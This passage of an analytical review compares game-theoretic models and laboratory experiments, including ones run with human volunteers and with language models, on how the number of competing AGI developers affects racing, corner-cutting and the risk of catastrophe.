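How safely teams behave also depends on how they are connected. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) placed the same game on networks in which each team competes with and learns from its neighbours. The results barely changed when every team had the same number of neighbours, but unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few teams had many more neighbours than the rest. This suggests that persuading a few influential developers could change the behaviour of many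 others, though the simulations had at least 100 teams and the AGI frontier has only a handful.

### How well the assumptions hold

Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on any one race model, including their own. In the 2013 model, the effect of adding teams depends on several assumptions.

The model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a developer that finishes second may still deploy its system. If every loser later added a 1 percent chance of disaster, the total risk in the exceptional case would be about 5.6 percent with two teams and 7.7 percent with five, so the larger field would no longer be safer.

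Teams may also become less careful if the losers' precautions matter. In the no-information version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with enmity of 0.9, each state chooses 55 percent as much safety when both states' precautions count equally as when only the winner's count. This holds unless the states were already choosing full safety. The reason is that a state's precautions slow only that state, but part of their benefit goes to its rival if the rival wins.

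*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by all developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Losing then matters less, because some of the winner's gains go to causes that the losers also value. Suppose e and μ are both 1, capabilities are public, and the winner gives away half the prize. If the developers regard the donations as only 20 percent as bad as a disaster, the promise reduces effective enmity to 0.56. The risk of disaster falls from 67 to 45 percent with two teams, and from 83 to 70 percent with five, so five teams with the promise are nearly as safe as two without it.

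Such a promise would work only if developers expected the winner to keep it, and Bova and colleagues note that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt enforcement. Shared ownership, such as Google's stake in Anthropic, could have a similar effect without a promise. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also lets the size of the winner's advantage vary and argues that self-interest could lead countries to accept a moratorium.

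Real rivals differ in enmity. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on how badly its followers want to stop it. If a follower were 0.2 behind with enmity of 0.3, the leader could choose safety of 0.67. If that follower's enmity were 0.9, the leader could choose only 0.22. The rival that most limits the leader's safety may not be the closest. Suppose the follower 0.2 behind had enmity of 0.3, and a second follower 0.4 behind had enmity of 0.9. The leader would have to reduce its safety from 0.67 to 0.44 to stay ahead of the second. An American company might therefore react more strongly to a Chinese rival than to a closer American one, if it thought the Chinese rival was willing to take greater risks.

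The 2013 model assigns capability at random, so every new team has the same chance of being the best. In reality, most entrants start far behind. If capabilities are public and a newcomer is clearly too weak to threaten the leader, it adds nothing to the risk. This is a reason to expect the effective number of contenders to predict corner-cutting better than the total number of teams. Teams that merge can also pool their chips and staff, which might give them a safer lead, but the model leaves this out. Conversely, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing fixed resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed.

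Precautions do slow companies down in some cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release to do more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors. But customers may also want safer products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition over safety makes firms invest more in it, although strong competition in general can lower profits and leave less money for safety. This is encouraging for everyday failures that customers can see, but less so for a disaster that occurs only once someone builds AGI, because customers would have no earlier failures to judge by.

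Finally, teams in the 2013 model choose their safety once and at the same time, while real developers can respond to each other. Han and colleagues include teams that start safe and stay safe only while their rivals do. In a short race, this strategy succeeds only if the risk of a setback is as high as unconditional safety would require, because the unsafe team gains its advantage too quickly. Experiments such as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) use a repeated version of this game. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, so each firm's capability depends on its earlier choices.

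## Race models in which developers choose how fast to go

Going slower is a precaution because it gives safety researchers more time to study one system before a stronger one arrives. Three papers from 2026 model developers who choose their speed, and all three find that competition can push developers to a pace that leaves all of them worse off. The papers agree less about the effect of an extra competitor, and in a 2025 model by one of the same economists, adding one makes the others less reckless.

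### Splitting resources among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety makes the firm's AGI less likely to cause a catastrophe but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

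A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of n firms puts a share s of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If it wins, its AGI causes a disaster with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, and a disaster costs every firm 1. R is the yearly rate at which one firm would reach AGI if it spent everything on speed, and r is the yearly rate at which firms discount the future. In equilibrium:

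(r/R)(1 − 4s) + (n − 1)s − (3n − 1)s² = 0

Suppose firms discount at 5 percent a year, and their combined resources would produce AGI in a little over three years on average if nobody spent anything on safety. A single firm with all the resources would choose s = 0.17, a 17 percent risk of disaster. If the same resources were divided equally, the risk would be 23 percent with two firms, 25 percent with three and 27 percent with six. A lone firm hurries only because it is impatient, but a firm with rivals also hurries to win, and its own carelessness does harm only if it wins.

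Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms, above which firms expect to lose from the arrival of AGI but race anyway. With fewer firms, they can expect to gain. The critical number is three in the example, and v + 2 in general, where winning is v times as good for a firm as a disaster is bad. If firms thought a disaster was ten times as bad as winning is good, three firms would be enough to exceed it. These values depend on the invented link between speed and risk, and nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

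Firms would race at a loss "because other firms are racing," says Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize and still suffers if a rival causes a disaster. With six firms in the example, each expects to lose 0.09 by racing and 0.16 by dropping out.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer below the critical number of firms and more dangerous above it. The example suggests that this is because more resources shorten the wait for AGI, so discounting has less influence on what firms do. Discounting gives firms a reason to hurry if they expect to gain from AGI and a reason to delay it if they expect to lose, so weakening its influence makes them more careful in the first case and less careful in the second. If each firm's resources quadruple from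 their level in the six-firm case, the risk falls from 23.9 to 22.4 percent with two firms, stays at 25 percent with three and rises from 27.4 to 28.7 percent with six.

This complicates proposals to limit compute, because a tax on chips might make a race among many developers safer but a race between two more dangerous. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager examined compute prices and safety subsidies in a 2023 working paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. The critical number suggests that the effects of both may depend on how many developers there are.

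The result could also explain why some executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on AGI. UChicago Harris reports Bueno de Mesquita's view that such requests may be self-interested, because a limit on everyone relieves each firm of the pressure to keep up. Critics suspect a different self-interested motive, keeping out smaller rivals.

### The price of one more month

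In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan calculates how much danger another month of delay would have to avert for a lab to accept it. He calls this amount the lab's hurdle. His model covers a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab has compute that doubles every six months and chooses what share of it to devote to making models more capable. A slower lab builds up more safety knowledge before it reaches each level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all the labs.

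The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and the cumulative hazard H is its total over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan defines V as the amount by which H falls if every lab delays one more month. He gives V in percent, so a V of 1 percent means that the extra month lowers H by 0.01.

If a common rule sets one speed for every lab, no lab gains or loses ground on the others. Another month then only delays the labs' profits, which they discount at a rate r of 0.25 percent a month, so the group accepts the extra month whenever V is at least r.

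A lab that decides alone controls only its own share of the hazard. With N similar labs, its delay reduces the total hazard by V/N, but it still bears the full loss r. It therefore accepts the month's delay only if V is at least Nr, which is 0.75 percent with three labs.

It also falls behind in the contest for a commercial prize. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how much the market rewards arriving early. When N labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning by κ(N − 1)/N². This costs it κ(N − 1)π/N as a fraction of everything it stands to own, where π is the prize's share of the value of all the labs together. The lab weighs this cost, plus r, against V/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives the complete hurdle:

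V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the contest adds 7.5 percentage points to the hurdle, bringing it to about 8.3 percent a month, 33 times as high as under the common rule. This doesn't require a winner-take-all market, since a lab a full year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would win the prize only 55 percent of the time.

The hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent a month for two labs to 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Each added lab brings some value of its own, which lowers the prize's share of total value, but the number of rivals to overtake grows faster than that share falls. The table shows the resulting speeds and risks.

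| Situation | Compute spent on capability research (%) | Length of takeoff (months) | Probability of catastrophe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three labs racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five labs racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three labs, head start worth half as much | 8 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Three labs, head start worth nothing | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7 | 30 | 47 |
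| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

The 75 percent is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to match. The model therefore shows how the danger would change with the number of labs if the assumptions about three labs were right, but it gives no evidence that a race among three labs would be this dangerous.

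Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25 percent risk when three labs race. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69, and the racing hurdle is only 1.7 percent a month. He cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those researchers were not asked to assume a full-speed takeoff. If the risk were below about 12 percent, discounting and the divided responsibility for the hazard would make labs race faster than he assumed, even without a prize.

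The difference between three labs and four is less reliable than the difference between two and three, because four labs reach the model's upper limit on speed. At that limit, they spend 95 percent of their compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety and none on customers, but real companies need customers to pay for their chips. Five labs look no more dangerous than four only because they reach the same limit.

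According to the table, halving the value of a head start would reduce the risk about as much as removing one of the three labs. This value depends partly on how easily customers can switch to a later model, which governments could influence without changing the number of developers.

Nearly all of the benefit from the unlimited common rule comes from an extreme slowdown, in which less than a thousandth of compute goes to capability research. The labs would choose this to protect their own profits, because a catastrophe would destroy the companies. The model leaves out both the people a catastrophe would kill and the patients and customers who would wait almost six years for the technology. If the rule could delay arrival by only a year, the risk would fall to 47 percent.

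### If each lab adds its own danger

The racing figures above measure only how an extra lab changes the other labs' behaviour. Gan divides the same total hazard among all the labs, however many there are, so adding a fourth lab at the same speed does not by itself increase the danger.

In another version, each lab carries a fixed hazard equal to a third of the three-lab total. A lab counts the same amount of danger from its own speed however many rivals it has, so the first part of the hurdle stays at 0.75 percent. With the prize and κ unchanged, the whole hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Beyond three labs, an extra rival makes each lab slightly more patient, because a small head start is less likely to decide a race with more labs.

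In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab. If four labs each went as fast as labs do when there are three, the cumulative hazard would be a third higher and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 84 percent. With four labs, each goes slightly slower, but this offsets only part of the increase.

### One lab slows down, or all of them do

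If one of the three labs slows to the speed that the common rule would set, spending 0.06 percent of its compute on capability research, its rivals reduce their share only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction from putting all three labs under the rule. With milder restraint, one lab acting alone achieves a similar fraction of the reduction. If it cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

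When one lab slows down, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. Their chances of winning improve, which gives them more to protect and so a reason to slow down too. But getting further ahead can also become more valuable to them, because a contender with a small chance gains more from each step as its chance grows. Gan finds that after a small slowdown by one lab, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each lab keeps even without it, and speed up otherwise.

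For two labs this threshold is zero, so restraint by one always encourages the other. It rises to three for three labs, eight for four and 15 for five, so labs are less likely to follow one lab's restraint when there are more of them. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. Gan's condition suggests that such a commitment works best with few rivals or an enormous prize.

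In Gan's model, a joint promise to slow down would not hold without enforcement. At the agreed speed, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent to the group, far below what each lab would need to justify waiting on its own, so every lab would gain by speeding up again.

Requiring more safety research reduces risk much less if labs can still choose their own speed. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety instead of 5 percent, labs would raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit would lower the risk to 4 percent. Gan concludes that the White House Accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets companies decide how fast to go, would not slow a race.

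### Publishing every finding

In the same model, if every lab immediately published all its capability findings, the labs would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without such a rule. They would all have the same capabilities and reach AGI at the same time, so no lab could improve its chance of winning the prize by going faster.

The divided responsibility for danger would also disappear. One lab's research would move everyone's arrival forward by only 1/N as much as if every lab had done the same amount, and would increase the shared hazard in the same proportion. Each lab would therefore compare the whole hazard of a faster arrival with the whole benefit, as the group does under a common rule, and would stop where V equals r, regardless of the number of labs.

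Real publication falls short of this in several ways. A lab that publishes after six months has a six-month head start, so labs still have some reason to race. A lab can also withhold its best ideas, as Anthropic did with the details of its recent acceleration. Gan notes that foreign competitors would read the findings too. If they didn't publish their own, the domestic labs would still have someone to race against. The model also assumes a fixed set of labs, so it ignores outsiders who could use the published methods to build dangerous systems.

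### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Gan's model, each lab picks one speed and keeps it for the whole takeoff. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any time and can see what the other is doing.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far above the threshold the leader is. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

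A firm's profits grow in proportion to e^(αA − βB), where A is its own capability and B is its rival's. α is larger than β because a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from its rival's, so both firms earn more if they advance together. They can either race or pace themselves by moving along the threshold at speed g.

Profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard from racing is lower than this difference, both firms prefer to race, and no agreement to pace forever can last. When the hazard rises during the race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

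The second cutoff is (1 − g)α. A firm with a small lead that waits at the threshold gives up growth of (1 − g)α but avoids all danger until its rival catches up. If the effective hazard is above this cutoff, the firm does better by waiting even if the rival never slows down, so universal racing is not an equilibrium.

Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing can sustain themselves. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448 from racing and 0.3396 from waiting when its rival will race regardless. The difference is less than two percent, so even a modest chance that the rival would slow down in response might persuade the firm to wait.

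Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because firms give up less by waiting. At g = 0.9 the cutoffs are only 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are also more willing to pace themselves, since they care more about the higher hazards that come later in a race. Greater danger also makes firms more willing to pace themselves, provided they recognise it.

In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, pacing requires the leader to give up its entire lead by waiting while the follower races until it draws level. The leader does this only if safety is not too far behind. If the leader is already well above the threshold, waiting would mean a long period with no growth and continuing danger, so it races forever. An agreement to slow down may therefore be easier to reach before capabilities get far ahead of safety.

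This contradicts *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in whose model the size of the catastrophe deters nobody. Every player would suffer the same catastrophe, whoever caused it. If a rival is about to deploy a dangerous system anyway, deploying first therefore brings the prize at no extra risk, however severe the catastrophe would be. This no longer holds if a player can make the catastrophe less likely by holding back, because the rival is behind or would also wait. The two results differ mainly in whether anyone can still prevent the catastrophe that way.

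### Hidden progress

Fudenberg and Koh also consider unreleased models, assuming that a model becomes public, earns money and creates danger only after a lag L. A firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race undetected for that long, building a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival may then race too, but it never catches up.

The threat of retaliation therefore deters cheating only if the lag is short. With the values used above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard above the threshold, the longest tolerable lag is zero at a hazard of 0.5, about 0.2 at 0.7 and about 0.6 at 0.9, in the model's arbitrary units of time. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can survive any lag, because even a firm that could cheat unseen would rather avoid the danger. Below 0.5, firms race whether or not they can see each other.

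Transparency seems to help in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, whereas the 2013 race model was safest when teams knew nothing about each other. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model cannot react to what a rival does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms learn whether a rival has kept to the agreed speed, and they keep to it themselves because rivals could react if they didn't.

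Both effects could operate at once among real developers. Rivals can learn from a benchmark score how close the race is, which may lead them to cut corners. A trusted outsider's report that a company has not exceeded an agreed speed gives them a reason not to. Fudenberg and Koh suggest evaluators who work inside the companies, and name METR as an example. But METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic reported an acceleration when no agreement on speed was in force, so disclosing it could easily have encouraged other companies to hurry. The model supports disclosure much more strongly as part of an agreement to slow down than on its own.

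### Races between two countries

Most models of the United States and China have gloomier results. A 2025 report by RAND, an American research organisation, models how countries weigh the benefits of moving first against the dangers of losing control of AGI, amateurs using it to make new weapons, and a war between great powers. It concludes that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

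Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Both would gain from cooperating, which gives them the most economic growth, but each does better by acting against the other whatever the other does, so they end up sabotaging each other. Root finds that repeating the game makes the countries more competitive, although in many games of this kind players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. Decisive new weapons and the possibility of a first strike also make the countries more competitive.

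Cooperation becomes possible in his final version, in which the danger of misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI to others builds up over time. That fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that enough shared danger can make restraint rational. It also means that cooperation might start only after both governments believed the danger was severe, and either one would keep racing if it had doubts.

### When another competitor makes the race safer

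In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) concludes that two competitors are the most dangerous number and that each additional competitor makes the others more careful. This is nearly the opposite of the conclusion in his 2026 paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda.

In one model, players choose how loosely to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest that follows, but if anyone goes past an unknown limit, everybody dies. The risk therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. A player with tighter restrictions than its rivals weakens itself without making anyone safer, so in equilibrium all players choose the same level, which is determined by the player who most wants to win.

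Suppose winning is a tenth as good as the catastrophe is bad, the risk of catastrophe rises in proportion to looseness, and being 5 percent looser than a rival multiplies a player's odds of winning by about four. Polborn's exact equilibrium condition then implies a risk of at least 42 percent with two players, 40 percent with three and 38 percent with five. If being 5 percent looser improves the odds by only 16 percent, the minimum risks are 6.7, 6.1 and 4.7 percent. A simpler formula in the paper shows the risk falling faster as players are added, to 32 percent with five players in the first case. But that formula checks only that players can't gain from small departures from the equilibrium, and a player could profit from a larger one.

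These are also the safest equilibria. Everyone being completely reckless is always an equilibrium too, because one player's caution is useless if nobody else is cautious. More than two competitors are safer than two, but a single developer would be safer still.

The models disagree because they differ in how much of the danger from its own speed a competitor has to take into account. In both Polborn's and Gan's models, a slight increase in speed improves a player's chance of winning by an amount proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 1/4 with two players, 2/9 with three and 4/25 with five, so the temptation to speed up shrinks as players are added. In Polborn's model the deterrent hardly shrinks, because whoever goes past the limit dies whether there are two players or ten. In Gan's main version, each lab controls only 1/N of the hazard, so the deterrent weakens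 faster than the temptation. The 2013 model works similarly, since a team's carelessness matters only if it wins.

Which model is closer to the truth depends partly on why AGI would go wrong. If all developers use similar methods and lose control at about the same level of capability, the danger depends mostly on the most advanced system, as Polborn assumes, and further developers add little risk. If failures come from separate mistakes, such as one company's faulty training run or poor security, every developer adds another chance of disaster. Gan's version with a fixed hazard per lab fits this case better. In that version, adding labs can increase the total risk even when it makes each lab more careful.

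Where a new competitor gets its resources also matters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that it takes them from existing firms, which is reasonable for the next year or two, when the supply of advanced chips is nearly fixed. Gan gives each new lab as much compute as the others already have, which is closer to a rich government or cloud company entering the race with chips it previously used for something else.

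None of the 2026 papers fully captures how the number of developers affects agreements to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm that races from the threshold creates as much danger as two, because the hazard depends only on the more advanced system. A third firm could therefore also ruin an agreement, and the others would have to watch it. Five developers form ten pairs of rivals, compared with one pair in the model.

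All three of the 2026 papers assume that time or resources spent on safety reduce the danger. Gan tests this assumption by supposing that safety research produces no new knowledge during the takeoff. Delay then only prolongs the world's exposure to systems nobody understands any better, so neither three racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

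## Experiments with people and AI agents in simulated races

Race models assume that developers calculate what they would gain from each choice. But people also copy their rivals and misjudge risks, so researchers have put volunteers, and more recently language models, into simplified races. With more rivals, people take more risks in some contests and find it much harder to hold back by unspoken agreement. However, most of this evidence comes from games that have nothing to do with AI.

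### Two people in an AI race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, as the table of a player's earnings per round shows. Earnings were counted in units, and a hundred units were worth £2.

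| Player's move | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which would be the last. The player further ahead received a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the pair.

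With a maximum of 60 percent, a player whose rival always plays Safe can expect to earn 59 by always playing Safe and 49 by always playing Unsafe. If the rival always plays Unsafe, the player can expect to earn 5 by always playing Safe and about 27 by always playing Unsafe. Of these two strategies, each player therefore does best by matching the rival. With a maximum of 10 percent, always playing Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does.

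But a player who always plays Safe is easy to beat, because a lead of half a step wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race at 60 percent, a single Unsafe move against such a player raises the prize from 50 to 100, with a less than 7 percent risk of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to play more safely when the risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected players' appetite for risk in a separate gamble to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held in the main analysis, which covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Participants played Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

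In the 10 percent condition, the unsafe share was 64 percent. But the researchers added this condition later, and 69 percent of the people they recruited for it were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent condition and 43 percent in the 90 percent condition. The difference in the unsafe share is no longer statistically significant once the analysis controls for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

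The finding in the paper's title came from exploratory analysis after these predictions had failed. The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. If a player had just played Safe and the race was about level, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 times as high when the rival had just played Unsafe. In the preplanned analysis, which lets each pair have its own general tendency, the estimated effect is less than half as large and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Some pairs may have been more reckless than others, or players may have copied each other so early that the copying looks like a fixed trait of the pair.

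The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the estimated effect was in the opposite direction.

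Followers in this game also have unusually little to lose, because only a winner can suffer a setback. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, another laboratory race between pairs, players had to spend money to advance. Players who were level tried hardest, and followers tried least. A company that falls behind might gamble if it has little to lose and give up if catching up is expensive.

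Every race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had two players, so the experiment can't show how a third would change the race. It also didn't model shared disasters, since a setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk. If recklessness spreads by imitation, a larger field would contain more companies that could start the spread, but nobody has tested this with people in a simulated AI race.

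### Language models in larger races

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to language models and extended it to as many as five companies. In each round, the companies share a benefit of 4 in proportion to their speed, and every Safe company pays a cost of 1. If k of the N companies play Safe, each company earns:

- 4 / (k + 1.5(N − k)) − 1 for playing Safe
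- 1.5 × 4 / (k + 1.5(N − k)) for playing Unsafe

With two companies, these formulas give the earnings in the table above. With five, each company loses 0.2 per round if all play Safe and earns 0.8 if all play Unsafe. Pulling ahead also becomes more valuable, since it raises a company's prize from 20 to 100 if it was level with four rivals, compared with from 50 to 100 if it was level with one. Based on these incentives alone, unsafe play should become more common as more companies join.

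The researchers tested this with two small OpenAI models, each playing against copies of itself. The table gives the percentage of Unsafe moves.

| Companies in the race | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 16.2 | 83.7 |
| Four | 26.8 | 87.0 |
| Five | 21.9 | 84.0 |

Neither model played Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew. Each figure comes from only 30 races, so the small differences may be chance. In separate races between two companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe about 14 percent of the time and GPT-5.4-nano about 55 percent. GPT-5.4-nano may therefore play Unsafe much more often when a third company joins, but the researchers had not matched the two sets of races. Adding a company also changes the payoffs and lengthens the prompt, so Pham and colleagues do not attribute any of the differences to group size alone.

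The models may not have understood the game either. The main check used a different model, Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 685 questions about the race. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and made no mistakes looking up the payoff for a single round. But it correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time, updated that state after a move 22 percent of the time, and calculated an expected payoff 17 percent of the time. In another test, the share of Unsafe moves rose from 52 to 61 percent when the prompt spelled out what each possible move would earn and risk, although the game had not changed.

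Instructions had a much larger effect than group size. When the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If companies let AI agents make strategic decisions, the agents' instructions could matter more than the number of rivals.

Models also differed greatly from each other. In the first five rounds of two-company races, Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe 33 percent of the time, people 56 percent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83 percent. Most models had a narrow style of play, while the human players varied widely. Copies of one model are therefore a poor stand-in for companies with different leaders.

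### When more rivals mean more risk

Economists have varied the number of human players in simpler contests. *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015) describes a contest in which taking risks is always a mistake. Each of the 192 Norwegian students began a round with 100 points and could bet any number of them on a 20 percent chance of getting back four times the stake. Whoever then had the most points won a cash prize.

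The best bet is zero. A player who bets nothing against three gamblers wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51 percent of the time, whereas a gambler has only a 20 percent chance of winning the lottery. Yet students bet an average of 18 points with two contestants and 37 with four, and the share of bets at zero fell from 63 to 28 percent. The researchers doubled the prize for groups of four, so the average student's winnings were the same in both group sizes.

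When groups of four also learned the winner's score after each round, the average bet rose to about 51. Players took more risk after seeing a high winning score, even though that score came from luck. Public attention to the boldest AI company might have a similar effect.

Race models usually explain extra risk-taking as a sensible response to incentives. Here the extra risk-taking was a mistake, and more players made it when they had more rivals. If company leaders react in the same way, the models understate the danger of having many competitors. But leaders have advisers and more time to think than students playing for small prizes, although they may also be unusually competitive.

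Extra rivals don't always have this effect. *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests* (Spadoni and Potters, 2018) compared groups of two and eight players. Players collected chips from 100 boxes, and collecting more raised the risk of drawing a red chip, which destroyed the rest and cost them a fine. In one version, the player with the most chips won the prize. The average level of risk, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 38 with two players and 51 with eight. In the other version, each chip was more like a lottery ticket, so the player with the most chips could still lose. The average was then almost the same, at 36 with two players and 35 with eight.

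This fits the idea of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Extra rivals seem to encourage risk when the slightest advantage decides the winner, and much less when luck plays a large part. The results don't fully match theory, because Spadoni and Potters had predicted that having eight players would increase risk in the lottery version too. Their sample was also small, with only six groups of eight in each version. Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022), in *Competition and Risk-Taking*, find that having more rivals, and closer ones, increases risk-taking both in a tournament model and in biathlon races.

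If the race becomes more decisive as AGI approaches, a new contender close to the front might provoke more recklessness than it would have several years earlier.

### Trying less hard against a crowd

More rivals might also discourage people from racing. In a standard contest model, each player's chance of winning a prize equals its share of everyone's spending. The best amount for each player to spend is 25 percent of the prize's value with two players and 16 percent with five, but total spending rises from 50 to 80 percent. An AI industry with more companies could therefore move faster as a whole even if each company put in less effort.

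Psychologists have found that having more rivals can reduce effort even when the chance of winning a prize stays the same. In *The N-Effect* (2009), Garcia and Tor asked 74 students to finish an easy quiz as fast as they could. The fastest fifth would win $5. Students who believed they had 10 competitors took 29 seconds on average, and those who believed they had 100 took 33.

The researchers suggest that this is because people compete hardest when they can compare themselves with particular rivals, which is difficult in a crowd. In another study, students imagined meeting a fellow applicant at a job interview. Their competitive feelings towards that person fell from 4.4 on a six-point scale with 10 applicants to 3.2 with 100, although the company would hire a fifth of the applicants in both cases. In an imagined running race, only people who often compared themselves with others showed a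 clear drop in effort when the field grew from 50 to 500.

These findings do not suggest that six AI companies would race less eagerly than three. The leaders of six companies know who their rivals are and can follow each one's progress. Garcia and Tor note that the presence of a few other people tends to increase motivation, and that the effect reverses only when there are many. Their experiments also gave prizes to a fixed share of the contestants, while only one developer can be first to AGI.

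Later results are mixed. Duke (2013), in *Competition, Fear of Retaliation, and Concern for Others*, reports that Vandegrift and Holaday found the effect was not robust when competing harmed other people, as careless AI development could. Yang and Chattopadhyay (2023) found that large competitions can discourage people from taking part, even when the number of competitors may not change how much they compare themselves with others. A crowded field might therefore deter new developers from entering, whether or not it makes existing ones more relaxed.

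### Restraint without an agreement

Experiments with artificial markets come closest to showing whether AI companies could slow down together. In these experiments, each seller decides how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The sellers would all earn more if they all produced less, just as AI developers might all be safer if they all went slower. But each seller can gain by producing more while the others limit their output.

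An example with invented numbers shows why more sellers make this harder. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. Sellers earn the most in total if they produce 50 units between them. With two sellers, each earns 1,250 this way, but one that secretly switches to its most profitable output earns 1,406, about 13 percent more. With four sellers, each earns 625 by holding back and 977 by cheating, 56 percent more.

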